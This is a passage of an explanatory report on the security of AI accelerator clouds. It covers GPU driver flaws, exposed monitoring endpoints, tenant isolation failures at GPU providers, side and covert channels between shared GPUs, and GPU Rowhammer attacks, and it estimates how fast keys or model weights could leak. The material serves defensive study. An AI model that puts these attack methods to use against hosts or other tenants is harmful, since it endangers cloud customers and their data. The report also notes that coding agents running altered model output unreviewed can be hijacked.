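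The number of flaws that a company fixes depends on how hard people look for them as well as on the quality of its software. A month before the September bulletin, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, counted the flaws disclosed each quarter in the Nvidia driver and four other widely used programs. They expected AI tools to have caused a surge but did not find one. Disclosed flaws did increase across Nvidia's and AMD's AI software as a whole, but they thought heavier use and faster change were more likely causes than AI tools. The September bulletin may be the surge they expected, or Nvidia may have cleared a backlog in one go.

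Custom chips have no comparable series of bulletins to count. Their drivers do the same basic work in the same kernel, so they can contain the same kinds of error. But the drivers can be smaller, because a chip that only runs AI models needs no code for games or screens, and drivers for recent TPUs rely on VFIO for much of the work.

### Monitoring tools open to the internet

Operators also run programs on the host that monitor the accelerators. Nvidia's DCGM Exporter reads each GPU's temperature, memory use, power consumption and errors, and publishes them on a web page for other software to collect. In four scans between March and May 2026, Michael Katchinskiy and colleagues at the security company Lava found more than 2,000 servers where anyone could open this page. The servers reported over 12,000 different GPUs, together worth roughly $100 million. Help Net Security's *High-severity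 NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* reports that nearly 300 organizations owned the servers and that none of the servers required a password.

About a quarter also served debugging pages, which developers use to see where a program spends its time and memory. A visitor could keep some requests to these pages open indefinitely, and enough of them at once would exhaust the exporter's memory and crash it. The operators could then no longer monitor their GPUs, and AI jobs on the same server might slow down. The Lava team ran Nvidia's official container unchanged and found that the pages were on by default. They had first assumed that operators had switched them on by mistake.

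Nvidia announced the flaw, CVE-2026-47483, on July 28 and rated its severity 8.2. Since version 4.8.2, the debugging pages are off by default. Updating does not take an exporter off the public internet, so the operator still has to restrict who can reach it.

Some of the exposed servers were at GPU cloud companies. Voltage Park had the most, with 71 public DCGM Exporters and 672 instances of Node Exporter, a similar program that reports on the server itself. Voltage Park replied that customers had installed all of the DCGM Exporters and most of the Node Exporters, and its security team contacted those customers. The reply is partly fair, since a company that rents out whole machines can't decide what its customers run on them. In Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline*, Yakir Kadkoda, Lava's chief technology officer, blamed both sides, saying that providers add capacity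 faster than they can secure it and that customers often don't know what they are exposing.

None of this revealed prompts or model weights. An attacker would mainly use the data for planning, because Node Exporter can expose the exact operating system and firmware versions, which the attacker can check against lists of known flaws. The data can also suggest where export-restricted chips are located. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* reports that in October Lava found 32 of Nvidia's export-restricted B300 GPUs behind internet addresses that appeared to be in China. Lava cautioned that such addresses can be misleading and that the finding does not prove a violation.

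Node Exporter runs on Linux servers whatever accelerator they contain, so a customer who left it open on a Trainium machine would expose many of the same details.

### Linux flaws on Trainium machines

Custom accelerators run in servers with ordinary operating systems and are exposed to their flaws. In spring 2026 researchers disclosed a group of Linux kernel flaws called copy.fail (CVE-2026-31431) and DirtyFrag (CVE-2026-43284). Each lets an ordinary user become the administrator. The flaws are in parts of the kernel that handle encryption and are unrelated to accelerators.

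They nevertheless affected Amazon's AI chips. AWS's *Ongoing updates on Copy.fail and variants* (2026) lists seven versions of the Amazon Linux kernel as vulnerable, along with the machine images that AWS supplies for Trainium and for Inferentia, its older chip for running finished models. A machine image is the ready-made operating system and software that a rented server starts with. AWS released new images and told customers to launch new servers from them. On SageMaker, its managed machine learning service, new training jobs received the corrected kernel automatically, but customers with HyperPod clusters, which are used for large training runs, had to update the clusters themselves.

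On a rented Trainium server, the vulnerable kernel belongs to the customer's own virtual machine. A program that exploits it gains administrator access to that machine and can reach the customer's models and data, but the hypervisor still isolates other customers. The flaws are much more serious on a host where several customers' containers share one kernel.

A related flaw called Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300) did not affect Amazon Linux, because Amazon leaves the faulty module out of its kernel. Amazon had evidently kept the modules behind copy.fail and DirtyFrag. A cloud company that designs its own servers can leave out every part of the kernel that its AI machines don't need.

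### What outside testers found at smaller GPU clouds

Dozens of newer firms, often called neoclouds, compete with the large cloud companies in renting out accelerators. They specialize in GPUs, and their customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates these companies. Between April and July 2026, their team tested 32 clusters at 25 providers for known flaws and bad configuration. They did not look for new flaws.

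CVE-2025-23266, the three-line container escape that Nvidia had fixed in July 2025, still worked at several providers. In the tests, the team gained root access to the virtual machine that ran the containers, but did not try to break out of it. Nanos and colleagues conclude that platforms that put each container in a virtual machine are much safer than those that rely on containers alone.

In the worst case, several customers shared one Kubernetes control system, against the advice of the company that makes the software. Much of the cluster's software was more than two years out of date. The network did not block traffic between customers by default, and the program that controls containers on each server was reachable from the internet. The team found three possible ways into other customers' systems and built an attack using one of them in an afternoon. They tested it only between two of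 their own accounts, where it let one account run code in the other's environment. The provider took months to fix everything.

Another customer on that cluster sold access to open-weight models. Its users had probably never heard of the company that owned the servers. An attacker on the cluster could have read their prompts and altered the answers. Some coding agents run the commands in a model's reply without asking anyone, so an altered answer could give the attacker control of a developer's computer elsewhere.

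Another provider gave each customer a dashboard that showed only their own servers' data, but the access key behind it could read every customer's logs and measurements, including those of banks, telecom companies and a national intelligence agency. On a third provider's internal network, the testers could list 532 machines and connections, some belonging to other customers, because the default network group that contains everything was still active.

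The large companies did better, though not perfectly. One of Microsoft's Azure environments passed the tests of its container software, but another had an Nvidia driver older than the minimum safe version.

SemiAnalysis sells research on this market, so it has an interest in dramatic findings. The 25 companies it tested had agreed to take part, so they are not a random sample. This selection probably makes the results look better than they should, though, because the providers knew their machines would be rated. The providers either confirmed the fixes in writing or let the team check them. AI companies that can afford it already act on the risk. Nanos and colleagues say that the leading labs rent whole clusters without the provider's software on them, and usually let the provider's staff view their systems but not change them.

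### How far patching and virtual machines go

A cloud company could argue that every flaw described here has a patch, and that a separate virtual machine for each customer contains whatever the patches miss. Much of the evidence supports this. Wiz recommends at least one strong barrier, such as virtualization, around each customer, and a virtual machine separated the SemiAnalysis testers from the rest of the server.

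Patches can be incomplete or slow to reach the machines that need them. Nvidia's first fix for CVE-2024-0132 did not work fully, and the fix for CVE-2025-23266 was still missing from some clouds about a year after its release. Often the cloud company can't finish patching without its customers. AWS's *Issue with NVIDIA Container Toolkit (CVE-2024-0132, CVE-2024-0133)* (2024) announced corrected machine images five days after Nvidia's patch, but customers had to move to them. Replacing a kernel usually requires a restart, which a customer in the middle of a long training run has a reason to put off. Meanwhile, attackers have the public description of the flaw. The SemiAnalysis team wrote many of its test attacks from such descriptions, with help from open-weight models that anyone can download.

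How much a virtual machine protects depends on how the accelerator is attached to it. If the customer gets a whole accelerator, the driver runs inside the customer's virtual machine, and a flaw in the driver affects only that machine. If the provider divides one GPU among several customers with vGPU, the Virtual GPU Manager runs on the host and takes requests from all of them, so isolation between customers depends partly on GPU software. Nvidia's January *Security Bulletin* (2026) describes a flaw in this manager that a malicious virtual machine could exploit. The most severe of the 114 flaws in September, CVE-2026-47574, was in the manager's Linux version and scored 9.9, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026). Cloud companies usually rent out custom accelerators whole, which avoids this problem.

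The hypervisor can fail too. Root.cz's *Chyba v KVM na procesorech AMD* reports a flaw in the Linux hypervisor KVM that let one virtual machine on an AMD host read and change the memory of others. Such flaws are rarer and harder to find than container escapes, so the hypervisor is still a useful barrier.

Virtual machines also don't protect the services that customers share outside them. Even if each customer had a separate virtual machine, the dashboard key would still have given access to everyone's logs, and the network would still have listed other customers' servers. The provider has to separate customers in each of those services as well.

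People who use a chatbot or send prompts to a model over the internet do not each get their own virtual machine, because many users share each running copy of the model. Separate virtual machines would require a separate copy of the model for each user, and each copy of a large model needs several accelerators.

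## Customers who share a chip or a server

Accelerators are expensive, and a small model leaves much of the chip idle. A provider can earn more from each chip by putting several customers on it, but those customers may then learn things about each other. Noor and colleagues describe a basic trade-off between using the hardware fully and keeping customers provably isolated.

### Three ways to share a chip

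By default, programs on an Nvidia GPU take turns. A hardware scheduler goes through a list of programs and gives each one the whole chip for a short time slice (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026, *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*). Each program has its own address space, so it can't directly read another's data. But no program has a reserved share of the memory, and Nvidia warns in *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* that time-slicing doesn't isolate memory or faults.

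Programs can also run at the same time without partitions. Nvidia's Multi-Process Service (MPS) combines several programs into one context, the GPU's counterpart of a process, so that one program can use parts of the GPU that another leaves idle. The programs compete for the same caches and memory bandwidth, and a fatal error in one can stop all of them.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which Nvidia introduced with its A100 chip in 2020, divides one GPU's hardware into up to seven instances, each with its own compute units, memory and part of the L2 cache, the large cache that the whole chip normally shares. According to Nvidia's documentation, each instance has a separate path through the entire memory system, and one customer can't affect another's work. Nvidia designed the second generation of MIG, from 2022, so that a single instance could also serve as a trusted execution environment.

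| Way of sharing | What each program has to itself | What it still shares |
|---|---|---|
| Taking turns (time-slicing) | An address space, and the compute units during its turn | Memory capacity, caches, scheduler, driver |
| At the same time (MPS) | Little beyond its own process on the host | Context, compute units, caches, memory bandwidth, driver |
| Hardware partitions (MIG) | Compute units, part of the L2 cache, memory and its controllers | PCIe connection, power and clock control, some counters; also the driver if customers use containers |

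Customers can't always tell from a product's name which kind of sharing it uses. An older Nvidia comparison shows that a virtual GPU can either be a MIG instance or take turns with others on the whole chip. MIG also depends on software to set up the partitions, and one of the Nvidia driver flaws from May 2026 was an unsafe default in that software. AWS's *CVE-2026-24197* (2026) rates the flaw 5.5 out of 10, based on loss of service and no leak of data.

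### Data left in memory

When programs take turns on a chip, each can read data the previous one left in memory unless the chip erases it. In January 2024, Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* disclosed that GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm, AMD and Imagination had this flaw in their local memory, a small, fast area that GPU programs use as scratch space.

Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), who discovered the flaw, used it to eavesdrop on another user's chatbot session on the same machine, even from a separate container. According to SC Media, one large AMD card leaked about 181 megabytes for each question to the chatbot. The recovered text contained some errors; TechRepublic's *Attackers Could Eavesdrop on AI Conversations on GPUs* reports that the attacker's program showed "Facebook" where the model had named a different company.

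According to SecurityWeek, the attacker needed a program on the victim's machine listening while the victim used the GPU. That program could be shorter than ten lines. GPU makers released updates for the flaw, CVE-2023-4969. Programmers could also erase local memory themselves, but they had to check that the compiler didn't remove the erasing instructions as unnecessary.

Custom accelerators need the same care because software directly manages most of the memory on a TPU or Maia 200 chip, as it does local memory. A provider that rents out whole chips must still erase them, because another customer will use the same chip later. Erasing is simpler in this case, since the provider can reset the entire chip between customers. It is unclear whether Google, Amazon and Microsoft clear every on-chip memory when they reset a chip.

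### How waiting reveals a neighbor's work

Programs that share a link or part of a chip can leak information through timing, even if the chip erases everything. In a common attack on caches, the attacker fills part of the cache with its own data, waits, and then measures how long it takes to read that data again. A slow read suggests that the victim's data has pushed the attacker's out. The attacker learns when the victim was active and in which part of the cache, but never sees the victim's data.

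To interpret these timings, attackers usually run known programs in advance, record the pattern each one produces, and train a classifier to recognize it. They may learn which model the victim is running or how long its answers are, but rarely the text.

Taking turns on a GPU doesn't prevent such attacks. Kim and colleagues wrote a GPU program that runs an empty loop for slightly longer than one time slice, so it has to wait through the victim's turn before finishing. The delay reveals how long that turn was. From a series of delays, they could tell which of 20 image-recognition models the victim was training. Their average F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false identifications, was 94 percent, but it fell as low as 50 percent when the number of other programs on the GPU varied a lot.

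Separate virtual machines don't prevent side-channel attacks either. Jin, Guo and Zhang carried them out between virtual machines on a shared Nvidia GPU, using the GPU's translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which stores recent address translations.

### Leaks between MIG partitions

MIG should stop these attacks by giving each customer separate hardware, so researchers have looked for parts that Nvidia left undivided. In 2023 they found that customers shared a TLB in the first generation of MIG, and Nvidia says it fixed this in the next generation. *Veiled Pathways* (2024), by Miao, Zhang and colleagues, used changes in the memory's clock frequency, among other signals, to get information across the partitions.

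In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026) confirmed that on Nvidia's H100, one customer can't push another's data out of the L2 cache, which MIG does divide. But they found that a memory barrier, an instruction that makes earlier memory operations finish before later ones begin, affects the cache in every instance. The barrier slows one type of read by about 0.7 percent, which is enough to detect.

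A program causes barriers whenever it starts a kernel (a small GPU program). The language model GPT-Neo 1.3B started about 19,000 kernels while producing a single answer, so an attacker could follow the timing of its work. Gu and colleagues used three-second recordings to identify which of 20 language models was running, with an average F1 score of 94 percent. They also determined the exact length of GPT-Neo's answers 97 percent of the time when the answers were 30 to 100 tokens long.

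These results assume that the model handles one prompt at a time. If it handles several together, the attacker can see the answer lengths but can't reliably match them to prompts. Gu and colleagues argue that this assumption is realistic on MIG, because busy services need more than a fraction of a GPU. The side-channel attacks didn't work on the older A100, where starting a kernel causes no barriers. A victim could hide the signal by issuing extra barriers at random, but this would slow its own work considerably.

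Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, found that all MIG instances also share the memory-access counters in Nvidia's GH200, which combines an Arm processor and a GPU in one module. The GPU can read the processor's memory directly, and the counters track how often it reads each 2-megabyte region. After 256 reads, the driver moves the page in use to the GPU's own memory, where access is faster. The chip has only 256 counters.

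The researchers used these counters to send messages between two instances. The receiver reads one of its own pages almost 256 times, pauses, and then makes the last few reads. During the pause, the sender does nothing to send a 0 or reads many other regions to send a 1. Those reads take over the receiver's counter, so the count starts again and the page stays where it is. The receiver can tell from the speed of its next read whether the page has moved. In a test with 10,000 random bits, the channel carried about 8,500 bits per second with an error rate of 1.5 percent. Using two sets of counters raised the speed to 15,500 bits per second and the error rate to about 5 percent.

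They also built a side channel, which needs no help from the victim. The instances share a driver, and the victim's requests to it delay the attacker's page moves. The researchers used these delays to identify which of 20 small language models was running, with up to 94 percent accuracy, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. A classifier trained on a machine in CloudLab, a research network, was still right 72 percent of the time on a machine at the cloud company Lambda.

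Nvidia told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it doesn't consider this a security issue, because the leaks are coarse and customers who don't trust each other don't share NVLink, its high-speed connection. The researchers reply that their attack doesn't require a shared NVLink. The leaks are coarse in that they reveal no text, but they do reveal another customer's choice of model and prompt length, and Nvidia sells MIG as a way to keep customers apart.

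The test setup limits the result more than Nvidia's answer does. The two customers were in containers that shared one driver, because Nvidia's vGPU software doesn't support Arm processors. A provider that follows Wiz's advice to put a stronger barrier around each customer wouldn't place unrelated customers together this way. Virtual machines may not be a complete fix, though. *MIGraine*, a study cited by Nazaraliyev and colleagues, found leaks between MIG instances even when each was a separate virtual GPU.

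### Separate GPUs in one server

Customers who each have a whole GPU don't share its caches and counters, but they may still share the server's memory. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed that a customer on one GPU can detect the work of a customer on another (*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*).

The leak appears to come from the IOMMU, which keeps its tables in host memory. When the victim's GPU writes to many different pages, the IOMMU must look up many addresses, and these lookups slow down the attacker's reads of its own buffer. The delay was about 80 nanoseconds in controlled tests. It disappeared when the researchers turned off the IOMMU and returned when they turned it back on. Turning off the IOMMU isn't a sensible fix, because it also protects other customers' memory.

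The researchers estimated the lengths of a language model's answers with a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 means a perfect ordering. The attack worked only if they could tell where each request began and ended, which they did in six of nine test runs on larger models. They could sometimes also tell whether a model had refused a request, because refusals tend to be short. The method was about 95 percent accurate on one small model but failed on Mistral 7B, which answered forbidden questions at full length.

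The attack works best when the victim writes steadily to host memory, as happens with some models that are too large for the GPU and keep part of their weights outside it. A standard vLLM server that moved its KV cache to host memory in short bursts leaked nothing in four different tests. Large commercial services are therefore probably poor targets, because they have good reasons to minimize slow transfers to host memory.

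Servers with two processors usually have separate memory controllers for each. When Song and colleagues placed the attacker and victim on different controllers, the delay fell from 336 to 0.3 nanoseconds. A provider could separate customers this way, but fewer would fit on each server. The researchers tested only Nvidia GPUs, but the cause is in the host, so servers with TPU or Trainium chips could have the same weakness.

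Direct links between GPUs can also leak information. *NVBleed* (2025), by Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues, describes how Nvidia lets ordinary programs read counters of the traffic on NVLink. An attacker can use these counters to study a neighbor's communication without access to the neighbor's memory.

### How much a covert channel can carry

The speed of a covert channel overstates how much it can carry, because correcting errors uses up some of the bits. If a channel sends R bits per second and a fraction e of them arrive wrong, its capacity is:

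C = R × (1 − H(e)), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

H(e) is the binary entropy, which here gives the fraction of the channel lost to errors. For PAGE404, R is 8,500 and e is 0.015, so H(e) is about 0.11 and the capacity is about 7,500 bits per second. This is an estimate, because the researchers' error rate also counts missing and extra bits, while the formula assumes that errors only flip bits.

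The table shows how long it would take to send a 256-bit encryption key or 140 gigabytes of weights, the size of a model with 70 billion two-byte weights.

| Channel | Bits per second | 256-bit key | 140 GB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page counters (Nazaraliyev and colleagues) | 7,500 | 0.03 seconds | 4.7 years |
| Memory barriers (Gu and colleagues) | 1,570 | 0.16 seconds | 23 years |
| Host memory, separate GPUs (Song and colleagues) | 20 | 13 seconds | 1,800 years |

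A covert channel needs a cooperating sender, so these times apply only if the attacker already has a program inside the victim's environment that can read the secret. The program might have got in through a malicious software library, perhaps, and it can use the channel to send the secret out when it can't use the network. An attacker without such a program has to rely on side channels, and those in the table reveal things like model names and answer lengths.

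Stealing a large model through any of these channels is impractical, but an attacker who has already copied the encrypted weights may need only the decryption key, which is much easier to steal.

### Power saving that reveals training data

Even a slow leak can reveal whether a company trained its model on a particular document, because the answer is a single yes or no. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) found that a power-saving feature can reveal this. The paper studied Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a unit for AI arithmetic inside the cores of recent Xeon server processors.

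The processor turns off parts of AMX when no program is using them, and turning them back on takes time. After a long enough pause, a single AMX instruction can take up to 20,000 clock cycles longer than usual. An attacker whose program runs on the same core can time its own AMX instructions to learn whether another program has used AMX recently.

This can reveal training data because some models do less work on easy inputs. They stop after a few layers if one answer already scores much higher than the others, which happens more often with examples from their training data. By detecting these early stops, the researchers could tell with 81 percent accuracy whether an example was in the training data of a Transformer, the type of model behind chatbots. They reached 99 percent for a convolutional network, a type often used for images. Hiding a model's confidence scores, a common defense against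 such attacks, doesn't help because the attacker never uses them.

The attacker has to share a processor core with the victim, and the victim's model has to do different amounts of work for different inputs, which many models don't. Intel confirmed the findings, and Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024 that blocks the most serious variants. Kalyanapu and colleagues consider the most practical defense to be turning AMX off whenever a core switches programs, which increases power consumption by 2 to 12 percent. They tested only AMX but expect similar leaks in GPUs and dedicated AI chips that manage power in the same way.

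### What remains when each customer has a whole chip

Renting each chip to one customer at a time stops customers from sharing its time slices, caches and power states. It also keeps other customers' programs out of the chip's memory, where they might flip bits. The customer pays for the whole chip, even if a small model uses only a fraction of it.

Google and Amazon have long rented out whole TPU and Trainium chips, and their smallest virtual machines have one chip each. Amazon's software can assign a Trainium chip's cores to different programs, but those programs run inside one customer's virtual machine. The attacks on MIG therefore have no direct equivalent between customers who rent these chips. But a server holds several chips, so customers who rent one each could still share the server's host memory. A customer who rents every chip in a server avoids this, and large models often need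 that many.

Less is known about what leaks from inside a custom chip. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, write that custom accelerators may leak information through regular patterns in their power use and electromagnetic emissions. Much of the evidence they cite comes from reprogrammable chips, where researchers have reconstructed input images from power measurements. A TPU's compiler plans the chip's work in advance, which probably reduces timing differences between inputs but could also make it easier to recognize which model is running.

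Allocating whole chips to customers also doesn't separate people who use the same model. If two users' prompts begin the same way, the serving software can reuse part of the KV cache. The second answer then starts sooner, so an attacker can submit guesses at another user's prompt and time the replies. Research that Noor and colleagues cite shows that leaks through a shared cache can be enough to reconstruct private prompts. A provider can protect the cache by limiting reuse to prompts from the same customer, but the chips then repeat work whenever different customers send the same text. Timing can also leak information elsewhere in a service. Auditors found such a leak in a relay that hides users' network addresses in Google's Private AI Compute.

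## Bit flips in accelerator memory

Rowhammer is an attack that changes data the attacker has no permission to write, whereas side channels only reveal something about another program's work. The attacking program repeatedly reads its own memory, which disturbs the cells next to it. Page tables and the IOMMU can't prevent this because they check addresses, and the program uses only addresses it is allowed to access.

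### Why repeated reads flip bits

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the main memory of both processors and accelerators, stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell. The cells form rows, and the rows that share one buffer form a bank. To read any part of a row, the chip must open the whole row and copy it into the buffer. Each opening drains a little charge from the neighboring rows. Cells also lose charge on their own, so the memory regularly refreshes every row, at least every 32 milliseconds in GDDR6, the graphics memory on many Nvidia cards. If a program opens one row enough times between two refreshes, a weak cell in a neighboring row can lose so much charge that its bit flips.

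The number of row openings needed to flip a bit has fallen as manufacturers have packed memory cells more tightly. Hu, Brown and colleagues cite measurements in *GDDRHammer* of about 139,000 for DDR3, an older type of computer memory, and 10,000 for its successor, DDR4. They found that about 11,000 were typically enough on GDDR6 cards.

Manufacturers responded with a defense called target row refresh. The memory chip looks for rows that a program opens unusually often and refreshes their neighbors early. It can track only a few rows at a time, so an attacker can overload it by opening many decoy rows.

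### What one flip does to a model

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first Rowhammer flips on a separate graphics card. Accessing GPU memory takes about four times as long as accessing a processor's memory, so they had to run many threads in parallel to open rows fast enough. They found eight flips among the roughly four billion bits in four banks of an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. Even one flip can do a lot of damage if it hits the right bit.

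Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, with one sign bit s, five exponent bits e and ten mantissa bits m:

value = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

For the weight 0.5, s is 0, e is 14 and m is 0. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes the weight only to about 0.5005. The exponent 14 is 01110 in binary. Flipping its first bit gives 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2^15, or 32,768. The same flip multiplies almost any weight between −1 and 1 by 65,536, and most weights in a trained model are in that range. The enlarged weight then dominates every sum it is part of. The bfloat16 format, which Google developed for TPUs, has eight exponent bits, so flipping the top one is even more destructive.

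In tests on five image-recognition models, a single flip in the top exponent bit reduced accuracy by 56 to 80 percent. The attacker had to take turns with the victim on the same GPU and get the victim's weights stored on a cell already known to be weak.

### From a flipped bit to the whole host

At the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, three teams showed that an attacker can do far more by flipping bits in the GPU's page tables. A GPU keeps these tables in its own memory, alongside users' data. Bits in each entry show whether the page is in the GPU's memory or the host's.

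The attacker arranges memory so that an entry in one of their own page tables sits on a weak cell. After the flip, the entry points to another of the attacker's page tables, as if that table were ordinary data. The attacker's program can then edit the table to give itself access to any page in the GPU's memory. It can also change the bits that select the host's memory, and the GPU will try to read and write there.

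Hu and colleagues flipped bits on 16 of the 17 RTX A6000 cards they tested, but on none of the eight newer RTX 6000 Ada cards. The vulnerable cards averaged 1,032 flips per gigabyte, with a range of 233 to 4,051. Only about 9 percent of the flips were in a useful position, but the attack requires just one. After choosing a flip, the team gained access to all of the host's memory in 63 seconds on average.

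In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues attacked a higher level of the page tables and showed that ordinary desktop cards are vulnerable too. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that they caused 1,171 bit flips on a GeForce RTX 3060 and 202 on the workstation card. Both GDDRHammer and GeForge reach the host's memory only if the IOMMU is off.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) took over the host with the IOMMU on. The driver and the GPU communicate through shared areas of host memory, so the IOMMU has to let the GPU write there. The driver uses some of the data there without fully checking it. After taking control of the GPU's memory, the researchers changed this data so that the driver wrote outside its buffers, into Linux kernel memory. The IOMMU didn't block the attack because the GPU wrote only to permitted pages and the processor made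 the forbidden write. This confused-deputy attack gave the attacker full administrator access.

The team also demonstrated attacks confined to the GPU. They stole secret keys from Nvidia's post-quantum cryptography library while another program was using it, and copied a language model's weights. By changing a single branch in the machine code of Nvidia's math library, they reduced the accuracy of image models from as much as 80 percent to zero. This change is harder to notice than a damaged weight because the model's file and weights remain correct.

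To carry out any of these attacks, an attacker must be able to run a program on the GPU. Lin and colleagues focused on GPUs attached directly to a host or shared among containers. As with ordinary driver flaws, the danger to other customers is greatest when their containers share one driver. Giving each customer a separate virtual machine with its own GPU would limit the damage.

The last step of GPUBreach doesn't depend on the type of memory. A custom accelerator's driver also has to read messages from the chip, and if it doesn't check them, anyone who takes over the chip by other means could attack the host in the same way.

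### What error correction catches

Error-correcting memory, or ECC, stores extra check bits with the data. Nvidia doesn't publish the design of its ECC, but Lin, Qu and colleagues (*GPUThor*, 2026) inferred from the errors they caused that one check byte protects 16 bytes of data on the RTX A6000.

Any two valid combinations of data and check bits differ in at least four bits. After a single flip, only one valid combination is one bit away, so the hardware can restore it. After two flips, more than one valid combination may be equally close, so the hardware can detect the error but not correct it. After three flips, a different valid combination may be only one bit away. If so, the hardware changes a fourth bit, records a successful correction and passes on the wrong data.

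ECC takes up 6.25 percent of the memory on these cards and, according to Hu and colleagues, slows programs by 3 to 10 percent. It is off by default on GDDR6 cards, and GPUBreach reports that two cloud companies rented out such cards with ECC off.

Turning ECC on stops GPUHammer, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, because their bit flips are so rare that two almost never fall within the same 16 bytes. *ECC.fail* (Kamadan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already given reason to doubt that this protection would last, by demonstrating Rowhammer attacks on ordinary servers with DDR4 memory and ECC.

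GPUThor, made public in August 2026, causes far more flips than GPUHammer because it spends less time on decoys. It opens the rows next to its target up to 110,000 times between refreshes, 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer. GPUHammer's roughly 17,000 openings are barely above the 12,000 to 16,000 needed to flip the weakest cells on these cards, which helps explain why it caused so few flips. With ECC off, GPUThor caused 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation card models, including the A6000. There were 387 double flips and two triple flips within 16 bytes.

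The researchers could test ECC only on the A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that didn't let them turn it on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack took over the host on all four cards with ECC on, but the paper demonstrates this only on the A6000. In four of that card's 384 banks, the team found 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, and one triple flip that it "corrected" to a wrong value.

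An uncorrectable error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. The attack caused about one such error an hour, and the researchers estimate that this rate would keep a cloud server out of service 23 percent of the time. After nine such errors in one bank, which took less than 18 hours, the card reported itself as defective. Nvidia's warranty rules then allow the owner to ask for a replacement.

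The GPU also keeps running for up to 10 milliseconds after an error is detected, and an attacker with a corrupted page table can become the host's administrator in less than one. This attack works only with the IOMMU off, which Lin and colleagues describe as common on Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. The triple flip caused no crash, so the GPUBreach method worked even with both ECC and the IOMMU on. Finding suitable flips took about four days, and using one to control the GPU's memory took less than two minutes.

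| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on the RTX A6000 | Takes over the host with the IOMMU on | Works with ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Doesn't reach the host | No |
| GDDRHammer | 1,032 (average of 16 cards) | No | No |
| GeForge | 18 | No | No |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Yes | No |
| GPUThor | 114,000 | Yes | Yes |

The evidence that an attacker can defeat ECC and the IOMMU together is therefore one triple flip on one card. However, the team searched only about 1 percent of that card's banks, and the rest probably contain more triple flips. The A5000 might be easier to attack because it had most of the double flips and both of the triple flips found with ECC off.

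### GDDR6 and stacked memory

TPU, Trainium and Maia, like the largest GPUs, use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead of GDDR6. HBM consists of stacked DRAM chips. Nobody has yet demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on an accelerator with HBM.

| What researchers tested | Memory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000; GeForce RTX 3060 | GDDR6 | Flips |
| Nvidia A100 | HBM | No flips with GPUHammer |
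| Nvidia A30 | HBM2 | No flips with GPUThor |
| Memory chips on laboratory equipment | HBM2 | Flips after about 20,000 openings |

The laboratory result that the GPUHammer paper cites shows that HBM cells can flip. Laboratory equipment controls the memory directly, but an attacker's program has to work through the GPU's caches and memory controller and get past the chip's own defenses. HBM2 probably needs more row openings than GDDR6, but GPUThor's rate on GDDR6 was more than five times the laboratory figure. It remains unproved that a program on a real accelerator can open HBM rows that often without triggering the defenses.

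The failed attacks are weak evidence that bits can't be flipped in the memory they targeted. GPUThor's test of the A30 covered one gigabyte of memory. Individual cards also differ, and one of Hu and colleagues' 17 A6000s showed no flips even though the model is clearly vulnerable. According to the GPUHammer website, large tests are expensive because the memory is soldered in, so researchers have to buy a whole GPU for each sample. Results also depend on the attack method. In 2025, an attack on the A6000 produced eight flips in four banks, and a year later a better method produced more than 57,000 in four banks of the same model.

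Newer HBM has more protection. HBM3 includes ECC inside each memory chip, with 32 check bits for every 272 bits of data, and TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs with this feature turn it on automatically. On-chip ECC doesn't guarantee safety, because researchers have flipped bits in DDR5 computer memory that also has it. Nvidia's server GPUs from the A100 onward can also confine an uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it, which makes it harder for an attacker to stop other customers' work. However, these GPUs would still pass on the wrong data after a triple flip. Nobody has yet flipped a bit in the A100's memory, so press reports that GPUThor's takeover could work on it are based on this similarity in error correction.

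None of these papers tested a TPU, Trainium or Maia chip. A TPU has no ordinary caches, which might make it easier to read the same row repeatedly, but the compiler might not give customers enough control over the timing. If each chip has only one customer, flips in data would mostly harm that customer. An attack on the host would depend on whether the chip keeps its page tables or other control data in the same memory as the customer's program. It is unclear whether any of the three chips does this.

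### Nvidia's advice and longer-term fixes

Nvidia responded to GPUHammer in July 2025 by advising owners of its workstation and data-center GPUs to make sure ECC was on. It gave the GDDRHammer team the same advice. After receiving the GPUBreach findings in November 2025, Nvidia said it might update its notice.

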